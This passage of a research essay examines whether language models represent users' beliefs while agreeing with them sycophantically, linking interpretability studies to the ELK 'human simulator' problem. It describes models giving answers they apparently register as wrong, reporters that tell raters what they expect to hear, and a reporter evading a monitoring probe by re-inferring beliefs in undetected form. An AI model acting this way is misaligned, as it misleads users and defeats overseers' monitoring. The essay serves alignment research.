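Chen and colleagues analysed only questions on which the model changed its answer to match the user's opinion, because their patching experiments require a changed answer to reverse. This excludes the cases in which the user is wrong and the model is right, which matter most for the separation condition. The opinion heads are probably not just reflecting the upcoming output. The evidence for this is indirect: they act before the network retrieves an answer, and they have little effect when an answer changes for other reasons.

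There are many excluded questions, because Llama kept its answer on about two-thirds of those it knew, whichever wrong option the user named. Researchers could apply the existing probes to them. If the opinion heads still encode the user's answer, hydrogen, when the model answers helium, then the network represents the user's opinion without adopting it, and later computation determines which answer the model gives. If the heads encode no opinion, then the user's opinion reaches the last token only when it will determine the answer, and the network never represents the two views separately there.

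Larger models may also work differently. Chen and colleagues traced opinions in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and even these differed from one another. The opinion was concentrated in a few attention heads in Llama but spread more widely in Mistral and Gemma. AISI's results include much more capable systems, but they show only that wording affects their answers, not how they process the opinion internally.

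## Whether the correct answer is still represented when the model agrees

In the vault example, the predictor's state still reflects the theft while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. A model that answers "hydrogen" to match its user resembles this case only if its activations still represent helium, or at least mark hydrogen as wrong. Otherwise, the model is not withholding the right answer, and the user's opinion may have stopped the network from retrieving it.

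Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, calls these possibilities "registered-but-overridden" and "blind agreement", and argues for the first using twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five companies. "Registered" here means only that the activations contain a signal that separates false claims from true ones.

### The same heads for two tasks

Pandey built two tasks from trivia questions. In the sycophancy task, the user states an answer, right or wrong, and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this task "lying", although nobody asks the model to deceive. The two tasks had no questions or facts in common.

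He scored each attention head by how differently it behaved, on average, when the claim was false and when it was true:

Importance = length of (average output for false claims − average output for true claims)

For each task, he then listed the highest-scoring heads. Each list's length was about the square root of the number of heads in the model, so two random lists would share about one head. The last column below shows how often the model agreed with a wrong opinion.

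| Model | Heads | Length of each list | Shared heads | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 100% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 | 3.5% |

Across the twelve models, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 heads when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with another that required judging correctness, but fell to 5 when the new task didn't require that judgment. When the prompt told the model to lie, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was lower, at 25% to 74% in seven models.

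A head can score highly without affecting the answer, so Pandey also patched heads one at a time in three of the smaller models. Of the 15 most influential heads for each task, the two tasks shared 10 in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They shared only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, though about 0.2 would be expected by chance. He then traced the connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B. The effects of 275 connections on the two tasks correlated at 0.993, and results were similar in Phi-4.

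Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, however, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, so they do not play the same role in every model.

### Prompts on which the model did not agree

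Pandey ranked the heads on all the prompts with wrong opinions, including those where the model disagreed. Phi-4 rejected nearly every wrong opinion, so the ranking for Phi-4 mostly compares prompts where it is about to output "no" with prompts where it is about to output "yes". Heads that encode the upcoming answer would score highly on both tasks, even if the model did not represent the error when it agreed.

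Another of his results fits this explanation. In Gemma, the direction that the shared heads write promotes words such as "neither" and "none" at one end, and "yep" and "agreed" at the other. When he removed the sycophancy direction from Gemma-2-27B, agreement rose from 10.5% to 100%. This would happen whether the direction represented "the user is wrong" or "the answer is no".

Qwen3-8B is more informative because it agreed with every wrong opinion in a held-out set. If it did the same on the other prompts, the answer it was about to give cannot explain why its heads respond differently to right and wrong opinions. A probe trained on that difference also separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it ranked a random false statement above a random true one 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can represent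 an opinion as wrong and still agree with it.

But Qwen3-8B scored only 50% on the true-or-false task, as it would if it affirmed every statement. It may have been answering yes to everything in these formats rather than deferring to a user.

Pandey separated the prompts where models agreed from those where they disagreed. At each layer, he used the logit lens to measure how strongly the activations favoured the correct response, then subtracted the average for agreement from the average for disagreement. In Gemma-2-2B, this gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the final layer. Mistral-7B showed a smaller peak, and Llama-3.1-70B showed none. Pandey interprets a peak as the model computing the correct answer and then overriding it.

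The gap does not show that the model still represents the correct answer when it agrees. If the scores at layer 19 were +10 when the model disagreed and −10 when it agreed, the gap would be 20, even though the model never favoured the correct response on the prompts where it agreed. To be evidence of an override, the scores on those prompts would have to be positive in the middle layers and negative at the end.

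Pandey also compared models before and after further training. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B differ only in the training that followed pretraining. Agreement fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51. When he trained Mistral-7B to resist wrong opinions, agreement fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained on the sycophancy task separated true and false statements almost as well as before (0.836, compared with 0.844). Training can therefore change how often a model agrees without changing this signal much. It remains unclear whether the signal is present on the prompts where the model agrees with a wrong opinion.

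### Truth or the user's opinion

Chen and colleagues object that this circuit probably reflects truth more than opinion, which follows from how Pandey built his contrast. The user states an opinion on both sides of the contrast, so subtracting one side's average from the other's removes what they share, including the fact that the user holds a view. As with other sycophancy directions, averaging also removes most of what is particular to each opinion, so the remaining difference mainly reflects whether the opinion is true.

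Pandey does not seem to have published a reply, but one of his results supports the objection. He repeated the analysis with matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Some of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction for taste was almost perpendicular to the factual one (absolute cosine below 0.14). The factual direction is therefore not a general signal for agreeing with users.

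Whether the correct answer is still represented may depend on the model. The factual and opinion vectors in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* had a cosine similarity of −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B.

The objection does little to weaken the claim that models register errors, because a signal that tracks truth is enough to support that claim. But the separation condition also requires a representation of what the user believes, and Pandey's method is poorly suited to finding one.

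### How a wrong answer and an error signal could coexist

Chen and colleagues' probe results seem to support blind agreement, because the answer-retrieval heads encoded the user's answer when the model deferred to the user. Both this finding and Pandey's could be right, because the two studies looked for different information.

Chen and colleagues' probes picked one of four answers, while Pandey's signal only separates false claims from true ones. A network could represent "hydrogen" as wrong without representing "helium" at the token where it answers. The residual stream can also carry both the error signal and the correct answer, with different heads writing each.

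The correct answer could also still be represented at another token. Chen and colleagues probed only what heads write to the last token, but retrieval heads read from the options earlier in the prompt. In Sun and colleagues' persuasion experiments, redirecting one head's attention alone made the correct answer much more likely, so the content of the correct option was still available. But the persuasive text had also changed the routing feature, so the network may no longer have marked that option as correct.

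The prompts also differed. "Am I correct?" asks the model to judge the user's claim, while Chen and colleagues' prompts ask it to answer the original question. A model might check the claim only when asked to.

Pandey's directions for sycophancy and lying were most similar at 50% to 80% of the way through the network, and answer retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B begins just past halfway, so depth alone does not separate the two findings. But zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B made it agree more, while zeroing opinion heads made Chen and colleagues' models agree less, so the two groups of heads probably have different functions. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could compare the two lists of heads directly.

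A model's ability to return to the right answer is weaker evidence than it seems that it still represented that answer when it agreed with the user. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied questions where misleading cues, including a user's suggestion, had changed a model's answer. Resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the cue restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of held-out cases in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

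But those outputs came from a run in which the model answered correctly, so the patch itself may have supplied the answer. Zeroing the opinion heads avoids this problem because it adds no information from another run. When the model then answers "helium", it must have retrieved that answer from the prompt and its own weights. This shows that the model can find helium once the opinion's influence is gone, but not that it represented helium while it was saying "hydrogen".

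### Truth probes and sycophantic answers

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, examined Llama-3.3-70B's activations while it agreed with users. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and related subjects without any user opinion, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who stated an answer.

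In the sycophantic cases, the user named a different answer from the model's original one, and the model switched to it. In the matched honest cases, the same user named the model's original answer, and the model kept it. Because the model agrees with the user in both, a probe cannot tell the cases apart just by detecting agreement. A probe trained on these cases still separated them with an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations carry information about whether the model has departed from its original answer.

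This is stronger evidence than the shared heads, but the probe might be detecting conflict or low confidence. An expert probably raises the model's confidence by confirming its answer and lowers it by contradicting it. Ying and colleagues also found that the model switched less often when it had been confident. A useful control would include cases where the user is wrong and the model keeps its answer, because these contain conflict without sycophancy. Even a probe that detects that the model has abandoned its answer may not identify what that answer was.

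To test whether one truth direction covers different kinds of statement, the same team also trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic cases. A probe trained on all the data, including the sycophantic cases, did well on all of it, so a shared direction exists even though training on ordinary statements alone does not find it.

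The researchers supplied most of the false statements, so this comparison does not cover the model's own honest mistakes, though the sycophancy cases include some. The results were similar whether the team kept questions the model had answered confidently or questions it had answered correctly. The probe may therefore detect when the model departs from its own answer, even if that answer was wrong.

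Pandey argues that ordinary probes transfer poorly because they also learn features specific to each task, while a difference between averages isolates what the tasks share. He reports an AUROC of 0.83 when a sycophancy probe for Gemma-2-2B was applied to true-or-false statements, but his appendix describes that probe as an ordinary one trained on the full activations. A simpler explanation for the differing results is that Ying and colleagues tested only replies that agreed with the user, whereas Gemma-2-2B rejected most of the wrong opinions in Pandey's prompts.

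The geometry also needs care. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports an average cosine of −0.22 between truth and sycophancy directions in Gemma-3, which might suggest that they are unrelated. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether a probe transfers. They used a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary:

Similarity of a and b = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

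Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Steering gives more direct evidence that truth and deference are partly separate. In Gemma-3, steering along the truth direction made answers more accurate both before and after the user challenged them, but did little to stop the model from changing correct answers. Steering along the sycophancy direction did reduce these changes.

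Tuning for conversation seems to widen the separation between sycophantic answers and ordinary falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on the sycophantic cases in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the tuned versions. These probes are therefore worse at detecting a tuned model's sycophantic answers, although a probe trained on such answers can still detect them.

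The shared truth direction may also have little influence on a model's output. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while the shared direction weakened that preference. A monitor could use the shared direction to detect false answers even if the model does not use it to produce them.

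### Holding both answers at once

The result from Llama-3.3-70B comes closest to meeting the separation condition during agreement. In that model, a sycophantic answer coexists with a signal that it differs from the answer the model would give unaided. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that the user is wrong seems to coexist with agreement, though that model may have been affirming everything.

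Only one result involves a specific correct answer. Some attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B encoded that answer after the user expressed simple doubt, but the model had just given it, and the user had not suggested another answer for the model to represent.

In none of these experiments did researchers decode both "helium" as the model's answer and "hydrogen" as the user's belief from the same run. A decisive measurement would start with questions that the model reliably answers correctly. The user would name each wrong option in turn, and the researchers would keep every run, whether or not the model agrees. They would then train one probe for the correct answer and another for the user's answer, and apply both at every layer and token, including the tokens of the options.

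If the condition holds, the first probe should decode "helium" whichever option the user names, and the second should decode the user's option, whether or not the model agrees with it. The researchers could then erase each signal separately when the model agrees with the user. Erasing the user's answer should restore "helium" as the model's answer. Erasing both should leave the model unable to recover "helium", which would show that the correct answer was already represented in its activations and that the model was not simply retrieving it again.

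## User models compared with the human simulator

The evidence includes no run in which researchers could read both the model's own answer and the user's belief. Comparing the cases reveals other gaps. The table below applies the four conditions to the cases in which researchers looked inside a model. It leaves out studies that examined only behaviour, because an answer alone cannot show what a model represents.

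| Case | Content | Separation | Causal use | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | No, attributes | Untested | Partly, no unrelated push | Attributes only |
| Transluce's and Anthropic's decoders | No, mostly attributes | Untested | Partly, narrow tests | Attributes only |
| Munich user vector | No, attributes and intent | Untested | Partly, mostly answers about the user | Attributes and intent |
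| Steered education | No, an attribute | Untested | Yes, changes how often the model gives in | Untested |
| Assumed wants | No, wants | Untested | Partly, changes warmth more than facts | Wants only |
| False-belief stories | Yes, but a character's belief | Yes, within the story | Partly, answers about the character | Weak evidence |
| Opinion heads | Partly, a pointer to an option | Indirect evidence | Largely, by removal only | No, the user states the opinion |
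| Error signals during agreement | No, only that a claim is wrong | Partly | Mixed | Untested |

### Stated beliefs and inferred attributes

None of these cases shows a model inferring what its actual user believes about the question. Models inferred attributes and wishes that users had not stated, but they represented a user's view of the question only when the user had supplied it. The false-belief stories come closest, but the belief in them belongs to a character, and the narrator supplies the facts.

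Part of the reason is that researchers need to know the right label for each conversation to train a probe. They can assign an age to a role-played user or write an opinion into a prompt, but to label an unstated belief they must know what a person in that position would think. That takes a carefully controlled story or a survey of real people. The gap is therefore due at least as much to what researchers have looked for as to what networks contain.

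The separation column has few entries for a different reason. Studies of sycophancy usually discard the runs in which the user is wrong and the model is right.

Five of the eight rows include results from Llama-3.1-8B, so this one small model seems to have many of the parts of a human simulator, but nobody has shown that those parts are connected.

### The case for calling it a human simulator

The best argument for identifying user models with the human simulator starts from what helps a network predict text. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so it helps to track whether a claim is true. People wrote the text, so it also helps to track what people would say about the claim. The network's representation of either one would be a truth-like feature, meaning a pattern in the activations that gives opposite values to a claim and its negation, as truth does.

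A network should have few truth-like features, because it has little reason to track what a particular person thinks about every claim it reads unless the text is about that person. In a chat, however, the user's views always matter for what comes next. If this argument is right, the user's view should be among the few truth-like features in a chatbot, and it would be a human simulator's belief in a form that researchers can read. The search for truth that found Alice's opinion instead fits this prediction.

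The same argument suggests a way to tell the features apart. Researchers could search for one truth-like feature, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they find no more. If they find eight candidates, three yes-or-no facts are enough to identify the right one. Gaps in human knowledge could provide one such fact. On a question that the system can answer and people cannot, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for the system's own view should be close to 0% or 100%. To test for a feature representing a user's opinion, researchers would use questions that the user could not answer.

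The claim that the list is short is the weak point. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search and several related methods on data with distracting features. They took a set of school maths solutions and added signs of sycophancy or changes in punctuation or tense, all unrelated to whether the solutions were correct. The methods became less accurate when the added feature was prominent. On a set of political statements, most methods detected the statements' political leaning even though the prompt asked whether they were true.

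The test based on human ignorance also had problems. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which a good method should have scored near the middle of the scale. The methods were often at least as confident about the value judgements as about the maths, and one classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no combination was reliable. The activations may still contain a user-belief feature, but these results mean that a search for consistent features would probably return many others with it, so researchers would still need to vary the user's belief directly.

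### Copying an opinion or simulating a person

A critic can reply that the model in the helium example only repeats what it was told, while the human simulator infers what a person would conclude from the evidence they have.

The defence is that the two produce the same output here. Someone who has just written "I believe the answer is hydrogen" thinks hydrogen is probably right, so an accurate simulation of that person would also output "hydrogen". The example is therefore not evidence for or against simulation.

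Other results can help identify a simulator, because it should respond to some changes and ignore others. It reports what the user believes, so it should ignore how reliable the user is. For example, a beginner who believes the answer is hydrogen believes it as much as an expert does, so a simulator should give both the same answer. Claimed expertise made almost no difference to how often models agreed with a user. Simulation predicts this result, which would seem irrational in a model that weighs evidence.

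Two findings are evidence against a human simulator. Steering LLaMa2Chat towards treating the user as "college-educated" made it accept wrong answers more often, although the user insisted on them in the same words. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes", although both phrases attribute the same belief to the same person. A simulator should have treated each pair alike. Copying the user's claims, and doing so more when they are in the first person or the user seems educated, explains more of the evidence so far.

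### The user and the judge

In the 2021 scenario, the model simulates the person who labels its training data. A chatbot's user is usually someone else, who may first use it long after training has ended. On this view, a model that defers to its user has a different fault from the one Christiano and colleagues describe.

During training, however, the judge and the user are often the same person. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for example, vote on replies to their own prompts. If a network learns from such votes to give the answer the judge would accept, it can infer the judge's beliefs from the prompt. After training, the same network would infer the user's beliefs from the prompt and give the answer the user would accept.

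For this reply to work, models must be able to represent what a judge would accept and answer accordingly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is the most direct test of that, because Harris and colleagues put a description of the evaluator into each prompt. In their arithmetic experiment, the reward depended on a suggestibility score s:

| The user's sum is | Model replies "correct" | Model replies "incorrect" |
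|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Agreeing with a wrong sum earns a higher reward than rejecting it whenever s is above 1. Training used scores from 0.5 to 1.5, and the final test described an evaluator with a score of 0, stricter than any in training, so the model had to extrapolate to reduce its wrongful agreement to 21.6%. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions during training so that they no longer matched the rewards, wrongful agreement stayed at 47.6%, so the benefit came from the meaning of the descriptions rather than the extra text.

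In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles, each labelled with one of four editorial positions from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it for articles under the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model, which had seen none of the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels offset only part of the decline caused by training on them. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the articles, and may have favoured its style.

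Together, the experiments show that training can make a model's answers depend on a description of its evaluator. The labels described the evaluator's dispositions, suggestibility and slant, but not what the evaluator knew or had seen, and the researchers did not read any activations. A closer test would replace "this evaluator is 80% suggestible" with "this evaluator has seen only the morning footage" and check whether the answers changed to match what the evaluator had seen.

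### A simulator with no separate part

The term "human simulator" describes which answers a system gives and what it computes them from, so the simulator need not be a separate component. The computation might be spread across the network, or mixed with other processes so thoroughly that no probe can isolate it. In that case, a vector that cleanly represents the user would not be the simulator, and failing to find such a vector would not rule out a human simulator.

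This objection is correct, and it limits what negative results can show. It weakens the positive claim less, because that claim is only that some networks represent their users' beliefs in a form researchers can read and edit. The four conditions concern what a representation does, wherever it is. If editing the represented belief moves the answer in the matching direction, that is evidence of simulation, whether the edit changes four attention heads, as for the opinion heads in Llama, or many more, as in Mistral and Gemma. A scattered simulator would lose its practical value, though, since researchers couldn't switch it off without disturbing other things.

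### A base model as a simulator of writers

A more radical objection concerns base models, which learn only to predict text. People wrote nearly all of that text, so the whole model simulates human writers and has no hidden knowledge of its own for a direct translator to report. The closest thing would be a kind of pooled human opinion, which the network adjusts for whoever seems to be writing. If so, calling one part of the network a human simulator doesn't distinguish it from the rest, which also simulates humans.

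The best reply is that predicting human text requires keeping track of more than what people believe. Suppose a story says that while Noor was away, her coworker replaced the milk in the pitcher with almond milk, and that Noor then took a sip. To predict the next sentence, a network must represent that the pitcher holds almond milk, whatever Noor thinks. Writers let their characters run into facts, and what they write next depends on those facts. Learning one version of events and how each person's beliefs differ from it is simpler than learning a separate version for every speaker. The probe results on such stories fit this account, since the probes recover what is true in the story more easily than what the character believes.

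A defender of the objection can say that the "truth" in a story is only the narrator's view, which is another human view. Evidence that models have stable beliefs does not settle the matter either. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or a bet. The researchers then fitted a single number z to each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and predicted each yes-or-no decision from it:

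logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Each question has its own constants a and b, which stay the same across cases. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from one kind of question ranked the answers to the other kind correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

This supports speaking of what a capable model "would otherwise say", as the definition of sycophancy does. But a good human simulator would also pass the test, because it would base all 16 answers on one person's belief. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred beliefs changed as a model reasoned, so the belief may be a property of one conversation more than of the trained network.

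The objection is strongest as a point about evidence. In the sycophancy experiments, the model abandons an answer that people already know, such as helium, so it may be switching from simulating a competent science writer to simulating the mistaken user. In the vault example, the system must depart from what it knows without any observer being able to tell. Showing that a model does this would require questions that it can answer but its judges cannot.

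### Removing the user model

If researchers could find a network's model of its user's beliefs, the simplest use would be to check whether an answer depends on the user. They would run the conversation twice, once normally and once with the represented belief erased, and see whether the answer changed, for example from hydrogen to helium.

When the user has stated the opinion, developers can remove it from the prompt or rewrite it as a question, which is simpler than editing activations. AISI found that rewriting opinions as questions reduced sycophancy considerably. Editing activations is worthwhile only when the belief is unstated, or when the words that state it also carry information the model needs. For example, the person with the 1995 astronomy textbook never mentions nine planets, so the prompt has no statement of that belief to remove.

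Erasing the belief would have to be precise, but steering one attribute of the Munich user vector often changed others. A model also needs some picture of its user to choose suitable words, so the check should compare the claims in the two answers and ignore differences in tone and length.

The direct translator, like the human simulator, relies on a model of the human, because it has to represent what people mean by "diamond" and "in the vault" before it can translate the predictor's knowledge into those terms. Erasing everything the network represents about people would therefore disable both reporters. The erasure has to remove only the network's representation of what a person would conclude, and keep its representation of the person's concepts.

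An answer that passes the check may still be wrong, because with the user's belief removed, the network could fall back on a default user or on what a typical rater would accept.

### Penalising reporters that use it

A bolder use would be to train against the user model, so that a reporter scores worse the more it draws on the user's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues considered eight ways of favouring the direct translator. The first three in this table change the training data, and the others add a penalty to the loss:

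| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Let the person operating the vault label the data, since they know about their own tricks | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who would spot any trick a human could devise |
| Use AI assistants to extend what people understand | The predictor may learn things faster than any affordable form of science can explain them |
| Have people adopt the model of the world that predicts best | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
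| Penalise complexity | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complex than simulating a person |
| Penalise computing time | Simulating a person well enough for the training cases may be quick |
| Penalise reading the predictor's late results | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
| Penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors | A simulator can recognise its own predictor and talk nonsense to any other |
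| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator can learn to look consistent to a human checker |

They regard the penalties on computing time and on inconsistency as the most open, because the counterexamples depend on details that a clever choice of training data might change. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals submitted in early 2022, of which 32 won prizes, and notes that most explored approaches the centre had already considered.

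The penalty on late results is closest to a penalty on the user model. The predictor works out events in order and produces the footage at the end. A direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator must wait for the footage because its answer depends on what the observer will see. Penalizing the reporter for both its own computation and all the computation behind the results it reads should therefore favour the translator.

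In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The tampering ensures that nobody will believe the diamond is gone, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it detects either what people will believe or what happens to the diamond therefore answers "safe", and does so sooner than one that continues until the diamond's fate is settled.

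Something similar happens in Llama-3.1-8B, where the user's opinion reaches the last token several layers before the network starts to retrieve its answer. A penalty on late layers would therefore favour the opinion. The problem is worse for chatbots than for the vault, because the user's belief is often in the prompt, while the truth has to be worked out.

A penalty aimed at the user model itself could measure how far an answer A to question x moves when researchers swap the represented belief u for another belief u′:

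Dependence = average of |A(x, u) − A(x, u′)|

In the vault example, the predictor gives a 5% chance that the diamond is safe. Suppose one user is 98% sure it is safe and another is only 40% sure. A reporter that simulates its current user answers 98% and 40%, so its dependence is 58 points. The direct translator answers 5% to both and has a dependence of zero, so the penalty correctly favors it. But a reporter that simulates one typical rater answers 98% to everybody, and its dependence is also zero. The penalty would therefore remove deference to the current user but would not prevent the original failure, which is simulating a typical rater.

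A reporter could also avoid the penalty by inferring the user's beliefs again from the raw text, in a form the researchers' probes do not detect. The 2021 report concentrated on this harder case, in which the reporter models people from scratch. Training against a probe pushes the network toward this, and the probe would then stop working as a monitor too. Developers with a reliable probe for the user's beliefs may do better to keep it out of training and use it only to check answers.

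*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes the opposite approach. It accepts that the model will tailor its answers to a judge, and describes a better judge to it. The counterexample about the more careful observer also applies here. A model told that its evaluator cannot be misled might give the answer an attentive person would reach, and still not report tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

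### What the impossibility result rules out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* helps to show what a penalty on internals would need to achieve. Friedl and colleagues represent training as a causal diagram of variables, the system's decisions and its rewards. The developers can reward only what they observe. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training. A system that reports whether the code is correct then earns the same full reward as one that reports what the engineer will conclude. Their answers differ only when the code has subtler faults that would fool the engineer.

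The theorem for judges who make no mistakes in training covers only methods with no preference between two such systems. A penalty on the user model is a preference, so the theorem does not apply to it. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. The penalty must also favour the honest system, but the one defined above treats the honest system the same as a simulator of the typical rater.

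Their result for judges whose mistakes can be learned is harder to overcome, because an honest system then loses some reward. If raters mark the true answer wrong in 5% of cases, an honest system loses about 5% of the available reward, and any penalty has to lower the simulator's reward by more than that.

Both results assume that the judge reasons correctly from what it observes, that every question is only about the value of some variable, and that the system never misperceives its inputs. In the same framework, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system is honest exactly when its answers are true. The difficulty is therefore how the system generalises from cases that people can check, not that the wrong thing is rewarded in those cases.

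### An experiment with four cupboards

The following experiment is an illustration, not a published study. It separately varies what is true, what the user could see, and what the user says, which most existing tests change together.

Priya works at a swimming pool. A chatbot can read the pool's equipment log, but Priya has not read it. The log records that staff put the first-aid kit in the red cupboard at nine o'clock while Priya was there, that she went home at noon, and that a colleague moved the kit to the green cupboard at three. In the evening she asks the chatbot where the kit is, and adds that before her shift she would have guessed the blue cupboard. She has since seen the kit in the red cupboard, so she no longer believes it is in the blue one, even though she mentions it.

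Three hypotheses about the chatbot now predict three different answers. Each of the lower rows replaces one fact with the white cupboard and keeps the others fixed:

| Kit is in | Priya last saw it in | Priya mentions | Direct translator | Human simulator | Copies the user's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | Blue | Green | Red | Blue |
| White | Red | Blue | White | Red | Blue |
| Green | White | Blue | Green | White | Blue |
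| Green | Red | White | Green | Red | White |

Researchers would rotate the colours and the order of the log entries, so that a preference for the latest entry or for a particular colour could not produce the pattern. They could also tell the model that a supervisor will mark its answer, and add a log entry in which the supervisor last saw the kit in a fifth, yellow cupboard. A model that simulates its judge would then answer "yellow", while one that simulates its user would still answer "red".

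A capable chatbot will probably read the log and answer "green" every time. To recreate the training pressure in the vault example, researchers could train a copy of the model on feedback from people who know only what the user knows, using cases in which the user saw every move. The direct translator and the human simulator would earn the same rewards in these cases, and copying the user's words would fail whenever the user mentioned the wrong cupboard. Researchers would keep the cases in which someone moves the kit after the user leaves out of training and use them as the test. They could also train a second copy with raters who sometimes missed a move, which should favour the human simulator.

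Researchers would learn more from the activations than from the answers. They would train separate probes for where the kit is, where the user last saw it and which cupboard the user mentioned, and apply them to every run, whatever the model answered. Where Priya last saw the kit depends on both its location and when she was present, so a linear classifier given only the words should predict it poorly. Steering that representation from red to white should change a human simulator's answer to "white", while a random change of the same size to the activations should not. A direct translator should still answer "green" after the steering.

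Probing the untrained chatbot would also be useful. If it answers "green" while its activations represent Priya as believing "red", it has inferred her mistake from what she saw without repeating it. It could use the same information to tell her that someone moved the kit after she went home.
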